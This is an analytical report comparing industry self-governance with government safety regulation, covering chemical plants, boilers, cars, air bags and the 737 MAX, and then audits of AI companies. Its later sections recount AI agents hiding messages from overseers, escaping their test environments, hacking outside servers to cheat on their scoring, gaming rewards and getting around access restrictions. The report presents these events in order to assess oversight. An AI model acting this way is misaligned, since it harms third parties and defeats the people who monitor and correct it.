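*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examines a voluntary safety programme using 23,780 plant-years of data (a plant-year is one plant observed for one year) from 1988 to 2001. The plants had 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Members had 1.59 accidents per 100 plant-years, compared with 1.12 for non-members. But after correcting for who joined, the study found that the programme prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 member plants a year, a reduction of 69 percent.

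That estimate is probably too high. It implies that without the programme members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plant-years, nearly four times the rate at other plants. That would be about 340 accidents at members' plants over the whole period, more than the 304 that happened at all plants. The result is also significant only at the 10 percent level, rather than the usual 5 percent. A second method, matching members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plant-years. That is easier to believe, although matching can't account for differences the researchers didn't observe. In their 2014 paper, Li and colleagues repeated the main analysis for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction. The benefit may have been limited to the early years, or other companies may have caught up.

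If Responsible Care did reduce accidents while its members' pollution rose, cost may explain the difference. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran note that an accident exposes a company to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and that managers can prevent some accidents fairly cheaply by paying closer attention. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and because the law didn't restrict some of the chemicals, a company might gain nothing by releasing less. Self-governance would then work better for harms that the company pays for. An AI developer has a commercial reason to stop its agent from deleting a customer's files, but less reason to protect strangers whose accounts the agent might break into, unless those strangers can sue.

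Pollution figures can therefore show whether companies keep a promise that outsiders can measure, but they are a poor guide to accident risk. Accident records are little help in judging a single company. At the average rate in these data, a plant has an 88 percent chance of going ten years without a serious accident, and a plant twice as dangerous still has a 77 percent chance. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran pooled thousands of plants to address this problem, and even then their two estimates differ by a factor of more than four. There are only a few frontier AI developers to pool, and their products change every few months. Developers can count thousands of an agent's small mistakes, such as wrong orders, but a fall in these may be as poor a guide to the risk of a disaster as a fall in toxic releases is to the risk of an explosion.

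## Evaluations of government safety rules for boilers, cars and aircraft

Serious accidents are too rare at any one chemical plant to show much about its safety, but a whole technology can have enough of them to count. The US government has set safety rules for steamboat boilers since 1838, for aircraft since 1926 and for cars since the 1960s, and researchers have tried to estimate how many deaths these rules prevented. Their findings can be used to judge a rule's quality (the harm it prevents relative to its cost) separately from how well it fits the hazard. The American air-bag rule, for example, fitted the hazard poorly for years, yet air bags saved far more people than they killed.

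### Two laws for the same boilers

Steamboats on the Mississippi and its tributaries used high-pressure boilers that sometimes burst. Alabama began requiring inspections in 1826 and other states followed, but Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls these laws virtually ineffective because each applied only to travel within one state. In April 1838 an explosion on the *Moselle* near Cincinnati killed 151 people, and Congress passed the first federal safety law that summer.

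The 1838 act required two boiler inspections a year. The U.S. Congress barred anyone with an interest in making steam engines from serving as an inspector, but it overlooked a more obvious conflict of interest. Inspectors' only income was the $5 that a boat's owner paid them for each inspection, according to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994). The act set no criteria for passing a boiler. Many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent, and even a careful visual inspection revealed little about whether a boiler would hold. The act also made an explosion evidence of negligence in court, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages.

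In 1852 Congress replaced this system for passenger boats with a much more detailed one, under which the government now paid the inspectors. Once a year they filled each boiler with water and raised the pressure to one and a half times its working level, which the law capped at 110 pounds per square inch. A boiler that fails this test splits or leaks instead of exploding as it would if full of steam. The act also required safety valves, one of them in a locked case to prevent the crew from tampering with it, and iron plates stamped with their quality. Inspectors licensed the engineers and pilots and could order changes at any time.

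Langlois and colleagues estimated explosions and deaths per mile travelled by each passenger or crew member. The table averages their yearly figures over four periods.

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1831–38, before the first act | 19.5 | 208 |
| 1839–45, under the first act | 10.4 | 78 |
| 1846–52, under the first act | 8.2 | 98 |
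| 1853–60, under the second act | 2.3 | 28 |

Steamboat travel was already getting safer before any federal law, so a simple before-and-after comparison would make both laws look successful. Explosions fell by nearly half after the 1838 act, but when Langlois and colleagues allowed for the earlier trend and for the boats' age and crowding, they found that the act had no detectable effect. Their main calculation implies that the 1852 act cut the rate of explosions by about 65 percent and the rate of deaths by about 83 percent. They also tested false dates for the second law. The years 1848 and 1850 showed no significant effect, and 1854 and 1856 showed weaker ones, so something probably did change around 1852.

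The act may not have caused all of the improvement. Better water gauges and a new kind of pump, which kept water flowing into the boiler while a boat was docked, spread in the years just before it. Langlois and colleagues also used the earlier trend to project how many explosions there would have been without the act. The actual rate was 77 percent below the projection in 1853 but only 42 percent below it in 1860, which suggests that the act partly brought forward improvements that would have happened anyway.

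The historian John Burke argued in 1966 that an unregulated system was failing until enlightened federal rules replaced it. Langlois and colleagues dispute this, and suggest that government research may have done more for safety than government rules. In the 1830s the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers burst, and its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that water inside a boiler turned into explosive hydrogen. But the first report had a print run of only 500, and most people who worked with boilers never saw it. In 1849, the government printed 10,000 copies of a report that included long extracts from it.

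Officials could also make bad choices under the 1852 act. The Treasury introduced a controversial device on steamboats, the Evans safety guard, which *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes as a failure of "scientific technology". Still, the more detailed and intrusive of the steamboat acts was the one that worked, which is evidence against the idea that imposed rules must be clumsy.

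### A private code that became law

The federal steamboat laws did not cover factory boilers. Engineers founded the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) in 1880. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* counts 159 boiler explosions in the United States that year. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people and injured 117. The state set up a five-man board, which published boiler rules in 1908, according to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*.

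ASME published a code for testing boilers in 1884 but didn't form a committee to write a full boiler code until 1911, after Massachusetts had acted. Manufacturers had reason to want one, since a boiler legal in one state might be illegal in the next. The code came out in 1915. According to ASME, 49 of the 50 states and every Canadian province have now adopted parts of it by law.

For boilers, the case for industry standards is fairly strong. The committees that maintain the ASME code include metallurgists, chemists and civil engineers as well as mechanical engineers, and few state governments could employ such a range of experts for boilers alone. Users and government agencies took part alongside manufacturers, according to Invention & Technology's *ASME Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code*. The states made the code compulsory, so a careless manufacturer could not undercut the others by ignoring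 it.

The number of explosions the code prevented is less certain. *Pressure vessel safety*, an article in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's review, credits codes and standards for the reliability of modern pressure vessels. But steel also improved over those decades and insurers inspected boilers, so boilers would probably have become somewhat safer even without the code.

Peter Bartrip's *State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* describes how explosions of land boilers killed many people and led to official inquiries and frequent demands for action, but not to regular state inspection. This is another exception to the prediction that visible failure leads to law.

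### What safety technology did for cars

The first federal car safety standards took effect in January 1968. The most ambitious estimate of their benefits comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes the standards. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015) estimates that 613,501 lives were saved from 1960 to 2012, including 27,621 in 2012.

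Kahane estimates how many lives car safety technologies saved by working backwards from the deaths in a national database of fatal crashes. Suppose that 381 drivers die in head-on crashes while wearing belts, in cars with air bags and energy-absorbing steering columns. Earlier studies of crash records found that air bags cut the risk of death for such drivers by 25.3 percent, so about 510 would have died without air bags. Belts cut the risk by 42 percent, so 879 would have died without belts or air bags. The steering columns cut it by 12.1 percent, so 1,000 would have died without any of the three technologies, which together saved 619 lives.

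He concludes that safety technology made the average vehicle on the road 56 percent less deadly in 2012 than in 1960. Deaths per mile fell further, by 81 percent, because roads, medicine and the mix of drivers also changed.

The total is larger than the effect of the law because it includes lives saved by equipment that manufacturers installed before a standard required it, and by some that no standard ever required. Stronger door locks, for example, saved 1,127 lives in 2012. Manufacturers had generally introduced them in the 1960s under industry standards, which the government later adopted. Isolating the effect of the law would require knowing how many cars would have had each technology without the law.

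More than half the lives saved in 2012 depended on seat belts, which work only if people wear them. The number of lives saved each year rose from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988, mainly because states began to require people to wear the belts that had been in their cars for years. The rule requiring belts in cars had needed a second rule requiring people to use them.

### Whether drivers took back the gains

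Kahane relies largely on what happens to people once a crash occurs, so he could miss it if safety equipment led people to crash more often. The economist Sam Peltzman claimed in 1975 that it did.

Peltzman reasoned that a seat belt makes a crash less dangerous for the driver, so the driver has less reason to be careful. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman thinks you should belt* (2016), he recalls asking a research assistant to estimate what the death rate would have been without the rules. The assistant compared this with the actual death rate and could find no benefit. Peltzman concluded that fewer people were dying inside cars but more pedestrians and others outside them were being killed.

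Drivers would have to take much more risk to cancel the protection they get from a seat belt. If a belt cuts a driver's chance of dying in a crash by 40 percent, the driver would need two thirds more crashes to be in as much danger as before. But seat belts don't protect pedestrians, so even a small increase in reckless driving makes pedestrians worse off.

Other researchers soon challenged Peltzman's statistics. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*, from 1976, reported that his equations were unstable and left out important factors. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected to his use of broad national trends. Robertson adjusted the model to account for motorcycles, removed measures he thought distorted it, and found that regulation had reduced deaths without affecting pedestrians. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's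 Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the model with better data and found little or no offsetting.

Later evidence supports Peltzman's idea that people drive less carefully in safer cars more strongly than it supports his estimate of the effect. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found that drivers did offset some of the safety gain, but that the benefits of the equipment appeared to far outweigh this effect. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) note that most tests have found some offsetting, but that these tests used national or state totals, which can't show how individual drivers behave. So the rules probably saved many lives, though perhaps fewer than engineers would calculate from the equipment alone. Something similar could happen with AI agents if users stop checking an agent's work because they believe it is well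 tested.

### How air bags came to kill children

In 1984 the US government required cars to protect people automatically in frontal crashes, because so many Americans didn't wear seat belts. Manufacturers could choose air bags or automatic belts. Testers crashed the car into a rigid barrier at 30 miles an hour and measured the forces on dummies the size of an average man, with belts in one version of the test and without them in another.

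In a crash, an unbelted person keeps moving forward at up to the speed the car was travelling. An air bag has to fill before they reach the steering wheel or dashboard, so it must inflate very quickly, and its force is greatest at the start. A full bag cushions the person who hits it, but a bag bursting out can kill someone who is already touching the air bag's cover, even in a minor crash.

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) describes which occupants were close enough to an air bag to be killed by it. An infant in a rear-facing front seat had its head next to the bag. Most of the older children who died were unbelted and had slid forward when the driver braked. The agency stresses that closeness to the bag mattered, rather than height or age itself, but short drivers tend to sit nearer the wheel. According to NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air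 Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009), 33 of the 92 drivers killed by air bags were women no taller than 5 feet 2 inches.

Officials had known of the danger since at least 1977, when they discussed it in a rule. In 1981 a contractor for the agency built an inflator with two levels of force that could avoid harming children, and the government's analysis for the 1984 rule listed several such designs. NHTSA points out that manufacturers were free to use them because the rule set a performance standard. But the required test included no children, so a company that paid for a gentler system still had to protect the unbelted man and earned no credit in the test for protecting a child. Manufacturers voluntarily tested with dummies of other sizes, according to the NTSB (1997), the federal board that investigates transport accidents. Many children still died, even though the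 companies were free to solve the problem and had much of the knowledge to do so.

The first confirmed death from an air bag came in 1990. NHTSA warned parents about rear-facing child seats in 1991 and required warning labels from 1993, but it didn't change the crash test. In 1991 Congress ordered air bags in all new cars by the 1998 model year. Most manufacturers were already moving towards this because buyers liked air bags. Deaths rose as the bags spread, from 5 in 1993 to 34 in 1996 and 52 in 1997.

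In November 1996 the agency announced a plan to fix the problem, and four months later it let manufacturers use an easier test for unbelted dummies, in which a sled jerks the car backwards without a crash. This allowed companies to weaken their air bags quickly without repeating the more demanding crash tests. Over their first 27 months on the road, 1998 models had 0.48 air-bag deaths per million vehicles, compared with 1.43 for models from the two previous years. Parents contributed to the fall by moving children to the back seat. Early data suggested that the weaker bags protected people in frontal crashes as well as the old ones.

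The agency issued the lasting correction in May 2000, after Congress ordered it. The new rule added dummies representing a small woman, a six-year-old, a three-year-old and an infant. Air bags had to switch off when a young child was in the seat or inflate gently enough not to hurt the child. The agency also cut the top speed of the unbelted crash test from 30 to 25 miles an hour. Consumer groups opposed the lower speed because they feared it would weaken protection in fast crashes. The rule took effect gradually between 2003 and 2006. The first change to the test came 13 years after 1984, and the full correction came 22 years after.

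By January 2009, NHTSA had confirmed that air bags had killed 296 people, 191 of them children. It estimated that they had saved 28,244 people, or about 95 for each person killed. The ratio was much worse for passenger air bags. In November 1996, NHTSA credited them with saving 164 lives, but had already found 31 crashes in which one had killed a child.

The air-bag rule was therefore good overall but fit one group poorly. As a performance rule, it allowed gentler designs, but engineers designed for the body type used in the test. The agency improved the fit by writing a longer, more detailed rule that covered more body types.

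### Why the car regulator turned to recalls

Car standards are slow to change partly because companies can challenge them in court. NHTSA first proposed air bags in 1969 and soon required some form of automatic protection. Chrysler sued, and a court accepted the basic idea but sent the rule back because the agency hadn't specified the test dummy precisely enough. The government issued a new requirement in 1977 and cancelled it in 1981. Two years later, the Supreme Court held that the agency hadn't adequately explained the cancellation. The requirement first applied to 1987 models, 18 years after the original proposal.

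The legal scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst describe how this affected the agency in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990). Judges demanded detailed evidence for each new standard but readily upheld recalls, for which the agency mainly had to show that a part was failing in significant numbers. The agency therefore shifted its effort from standards to recalls. Political pressure encouraged the same shift. When the agency required manufacturers to fit devices that kept a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up, drivers were furious, and Congress banned the requirement in 1974.

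Mashaw and Harfst think safety suffered, because defective parts cause only a small share of crashes and recalls come after the cars are on the road. The agency did keep writing standards, though, and later required electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to keep a car from skidding. Kahane credits the technology with saving 1,362 lives in 2012. The courts' scrutiny also had benefits, since the Chrysler ruling led to a more exact test and the Supreme Court's decision kept the government from dropping automatic protection without a good reason.

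### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of an airliner before airlines can fly passengers in it. The agency has never had enough engineers to check every part, so it authorises the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. By the time Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees worked in the unit that did this checking, supervised by an FAA office with a few dozen staff. Boeing paid its employees for this work, much as boat owners had paid the inspectors of 1838. In October 2018 Congress passed a law that pushed the FAA to delegate more.

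The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the plane handled in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 the same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157.

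A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators reported in October 2019 that FAA staff had not understood MCAS well enough to assess it. Boeing had greatly increased how far the software could move the plane's tail, but key FAA engineers did not know this, and the safety documents they received did not fully reflect the change. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and react within a few seconds. The House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. In an internal survey in 2016, 39 percent of the Boeing employees who did checks for the FAA reported undue pressure.

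A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary defended delegation, concluding in January 2020 that the system was basically sound and that treating the MAX as an entirely new plane would not have made it safer. US airlines' safety record gives this view some support. From February 2009 to January 2025, they had no crash that killed more than one person, and their planes were approved under a system that relied heavily on manufacturers' employees.

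But the FAA could rely on those employees safely only if they told it about the features that mattered, and with MCAS they did not. The rules were also at fault. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the model had complied with them, and the House committee took this as evidence that the rules were inadequate, because two of the planes had crashed within five months.

In December 2020, 21 months after the second crash, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change a plane's flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings that depend on those assumptions. It must also approve each employee who does checks on its behalf, and the law penalises managers who interfere with those employees. Congress kept delegation because replacing it would have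 required a much larger agency.

The 2020 law also created a panel of outside experts to review how well manufacturers used their delegated powers. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit but that managers could still retaliate against employees who raised concerns.

### How well regulators predict costs

A rule that saves lives can still cost too much. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared what agencies expected 25 environmental and workplace safety rules to cost with what researchers later found. The agencies' estimates were too high for 12 rules, about right for 7 and too low for 6, although people who oppose a rule often argue that it will cost more than the government admits.

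Some of the overestimates are less reassuring than they look, because the rules also achieved less than agencies expected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency expects a rule to remove 100 tons of pollution at $10 a ton, for a total of $1,000. If companies remove only 60 tons, the rule costs $600, but the public loses 40 percent of the expected benefit. Harrington and colleagues found that errors of this kind explained many of the overestimates, and the 2000 version of their study attributes the errors partly to companies that did not fully comply. Federal environmental and workplace regulators overestimated the cost of each unit of improvement about as often as they underestimated it.

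Rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, were the clear exception, because agencies consistently overestimated their unit cost. Companies under these rules could look for the cheapest way to cut pollution, and they found ways nobody had predicted. When the government required cuts in sulphur dioxide, industry's early estimates ran as high as $1,500 a ton, but permits later sold for about $150.

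Harrington and colleagues also suggest that overestimates persist because companies complain when an agency's estimate is too low, which leads the agency to correct it, but have no reason to point out an estimate that is too high. The study covers only direct costs. Economic models that include effects on the rest of the economy suggest that the long-run cost of regulation is 30 to 50 percent higher than what companies spend to comply. The findings therefore show only that regulators don't usually underestimate direct costs, not that rules are inexpensive.

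### What went with a good fit

The rules for boilers, cars and aircraft differed in how they tested for danger, who did the checking and how quickly anyone could change them.

| Rule | Test | Who checked | Time to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat act of 1838 | Looking at the boiler, with no criteria | Inspectors paid by the owner | 14 years, by a new statute |
| Steamboat act of 1852 | Pressure test of every boiler | Inspectors paid by the government | Inspectors could order changes at any time |
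| Air-bag rule of 1984 | Crash test with average-sized men | Manufacturers, with checks by NHTSA | 13 years to the first change in the test, 16 to the new rule |
| Certification of the 737 MAX | Analysis that assumed a fast reaction from pilots | Largely Boeing employees | 21 months from the second crash, by a new statute |

All four rules dealt with harm that people could count, so countable harm doesn't guarantee that a rule will fit the problem, but it does let regulators see when a rule fits badly. NHTSA investigated deaths in minor crashes one by one, which allowed it to connect them with air bags, and it could see within about two years that the weaker bags had helped.

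The quality of the test seems to have mattered more than whether government or industry set it. The 1852 test subjected each boiler used on passenger vessels to the real hazard, high pressure. The air-bag test assumed an average man, and the analysis of MCAS assumed a quick-thinking pilot. People died where those assumptions were wrong. A private standard that made the same assumptions would have failed in the same way.

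Expertise helped only when the experts were independent enough to use it and had the relevant facts. Boeing's engineers knew far more about the MAX than the FAA did, but the officials who needed that knowledge did not get it. ASME's committees pooled knowledge better, perhaps because members came from many organisations and no single company's product was at stake.

The strongest claim for industry standards over government rules is that they are easier to revise, since a committee can amend a code without a vote in Congress. But an agency can also act quickly. Once NHTSA decided to act on air bags, it changed the test in four months. It had spent most of the previous decade issuing warnings instead, even though both it and the manufacturers knew that gentler designs were possible.

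## Audits of what AI companies have promised and done

Most outside assessments of AI companies score what the companies publish about safety, because AI agents have no record comparable to the deaths that regulators of boilers, cars and aircraft could count. Since July 2026 there have also been detailed accounts of agents doing serious things that their developers did not intend. Both are evidence on whether self-governance has failed, and on whether the standards were missing, broken or inadequate.

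### Scores for published evidence

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release and protect them from theft. Nine more companies had signed by July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments, based on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

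Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model. The average score was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero. But a company with excellent security could also get zero if it didn't describe its defences publicly, which might help a thief, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Some signatories also hardly develop models at all. The scores therefore don't show that companies broke 47 percent of their promises. Wang and colleagues put much of the blame on the design of the commitments, which were often vague and included no way to monitor compliance.

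Those commitments covered generative AI in general. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 prominent agents that were publicly available at the end of 2025. They looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent and gave developers four weeks to correct the results. They found no public information for 135 of the resulting 240 entries. The developers of 25 agents had published no results from their own safety tests, and 23 agents had no public information about testing by outsiders.

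Only four of the agents had their own system card, a document in which a developer describes a system's abilities and safety tests. They were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A card for the underlying model is a poor substitute, because a model that is safe in a chat window may behave differently once it has tools, memory and access to a customer's accounts. Nearly all the agents ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and a firm can build an agent on a well-tested model without anyone testing the combination. Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of Perplexity's Comet, for example, which carries out tasks in a web browser and gives users little chance to step in before it finishes.

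The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on expert judgement. The institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, collected evidence on nine companies from public documents and a company survey up to 3 June 2026. Seven reviewers used 37 indicators to grade each company in six areas. They chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the overall results, on a scale where an A counts as 4 points, and the grades in three of the six areas. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans for preventing AI from escaping human control.

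| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
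| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

The top three companies got their best grades for sharing information and their worst for existential safety. Of the eight companies the institute had also graded six months earlier, four got lower grades this time and only Meta got a higher one. Some reviewers want stricter regulation, and one runs a group that campaigns for it, so the ranking of the companies is probably more reliable than the grades.

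The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to dangerous limits. Some companies now say that whether they pause will depend on their competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the voluntary system as eroding before governments had a durable replacement. A count of broken promises would miss this retreat, because a company that withdraws a pledge before having to act on it hasn't broken it. The retreat also conflicts with the economic models, which mostly treat this kind of restraint as binding.

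### What the scores missed

Scoring public documents can make a careful company look careless, as with model weights, or a careless company look careful. By 3 June, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI's agents had begun to leave one another unauthorised messages and reach the internet during training. An OpenAI team had noticed some of this, but the public did not know, and the reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment.

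The agent index would not have caught the problem either, because it covers only public products and the model mainly responsible was internal. The safety index did point to the right weakness when it recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of using models internally before broad use rather than afterwards.

A document can also describe a safeguard accurately without saying where the company uses it. OpenAI had monitors that read the reasoning its models write while they work. It ran them on many training runs, but not on the tests that went wrong in July.

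### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing how well several models could break into software. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access, and they had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

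The agents found ways to communicate and to reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test so that they could cheat on it. They got into dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Many agents noted that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, while others refused.

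OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. A team saw warning signs in late May. On 4 July the agents caused an outage. Security staff repaired the affected system, and the repair happened to erase the agents' message board. Those leading the response did not understand what the agents had been using the system for, and the tests resumed. The agents had a new message board by 8 July and were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came only on 19 July, by which time the agents were also taking control of one of its research clusters. OpenAI connected the two events the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

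OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. OpenAI also found that the setup and instructions used for ChatGPT made its models over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during this test. If so, the company already had much of what it needed to prevent the incident.

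Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment, and read over a thousand transcripts with the help of AI. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could remove information that wasn't public, though Wijk and colleagues say they noted any removal that mattered to their conclusions. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training or the company's response. The evidence for late detection therefore comes largely from OpenAI, which had no reason to invent mistakes but could have left some out.

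The investigators also acknowledge that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this affected some of their decisions in drafting, but they stand by their findings. The accounting profession's oversight board had a related weakness before Enron because it relied on money from the firms it oversaw. According to the news site The Decoder, METR has since described the access a thorough investigation would need, including running the models involved, reading complete transcripts and interviewing staff.

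### Incidents at other companies

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and on 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an outside partner's test environment had an internet connection by mistake. Meta revealed that its agents had hacked companies after getting internet access by mistake, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*.

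In September Anthropic argued that its incidents were limited, because each involved a single copy of Claude that kept working on its assigned exercise and did not try to hide its actions. But when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them. The same model had taken unauthorised actions in a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

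Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, some on US government websites. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department it might have information about a homicide. Anthropic calls the real-world impact of these cases minimal. It notified the agencies and briefed the White House. Outsiders can't easily check its assessment of the impact because it did not name the organisations, partly at their request.

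These reports can't show which company's agents are the most dangerous. A company that searches its records carefully will find more incidents than one that doesn't, and a count of incidents means little unless the company also reports how many tests it ran.

### What companies did without a new law

Outside pressure partly explains OpenAI's openness. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. Three days after OpenAI disclosed its role, Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies were demanding more details. OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date, and published it about five weeks after its first disclosure.

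In August OpenAI also announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the July incident and to early evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might reach the company's highest threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI moved staff to security and safety and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

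A research model gained limited internet access in September, and OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November the company's frontier training had no live internet access, and a central system could cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, meaning evidence-backed arguments that the risks are under control. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, because nobody can yet make a safety case for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Britain and Norway require something similar of offshore oil companies, but those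 companies have to convince a public regulator, and a developer that reviews its own safety case may accept it too easily.

Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, and stopped some tests of hacking ability until it had new monitors. After the October findings, it restricted some kinds of internet access during testing. The best evidence of its self-restraint comes from before the summer's incidents. In February it discarded three days of training after noticing that a model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for about a month, and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. It also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

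To see what these checks had achieved, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's public models did nothing as severe. This suggests that the checks prevented worse behaviour, although Anthropic designed and ran the experiment itself. The company also admits that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and that its monitoring had neglected evaluations, especially those run by outsiders.

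### Whether self-governance worked or failed

A defender of self-governance can point out that OpenAI told the public about a serious failure, let in outside investigators and accepted costly delays. Its disclosure led a competitor to find and report its own problems. Both companies changed their safeguards within weeks, whereas Congress took 21 months to change the rules on aircraft approval after the second 737 MAX crash. This is good evidence that companies can revise their own rules faster than a legislature, at least after a public embarrassment.

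A critic could respond that the changes came after the harm. OpenAI missed warning signs for about seven weeks, and Anthropic found its incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed one. Another OpenAI model reached the internet two months after the first incident came to light. California has since sued OpenAI, alleging that its safeguards were inadequate. The companies also chose most of what the public learned.

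The critic's case is stronger on prevention, while the defender's is stronger on repair. Prevention matters more if agents become able to do irreparable damage. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers doubt better security alone will solve the problem.

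Missing standards seem to have been the most common failure. OpenAI had not extended its usual safeguards to all internal tests. Anthropic did not ask every outside tester of its less restricted models to commit to a common set of safety practices until after the incidents. Most agent developers publish no safety results, which suggests that no common standard for reporting them has been widely adopted.

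The British test is a better example of an inadequate standard, because following the test plan did not prevent the harm. As planned, the institute had allowed internet access and Anthropic had reduced the model's safeguards.

Clear breaches are harder to find. OpenAI says early signals should have triggered a faster response, but it doesn't say anybody broke a written rule. Wang and colleagues could not tell a broken commitment from one kept without published evidence. Companies can also avoid a breach by keeping their promises vague or withdrawing them. Based on this evidence, a law that only enforced companies' existing promises would probably not have prevented the July incident, because those promises did not clearly cover what went wrong.

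### Competition as a cause

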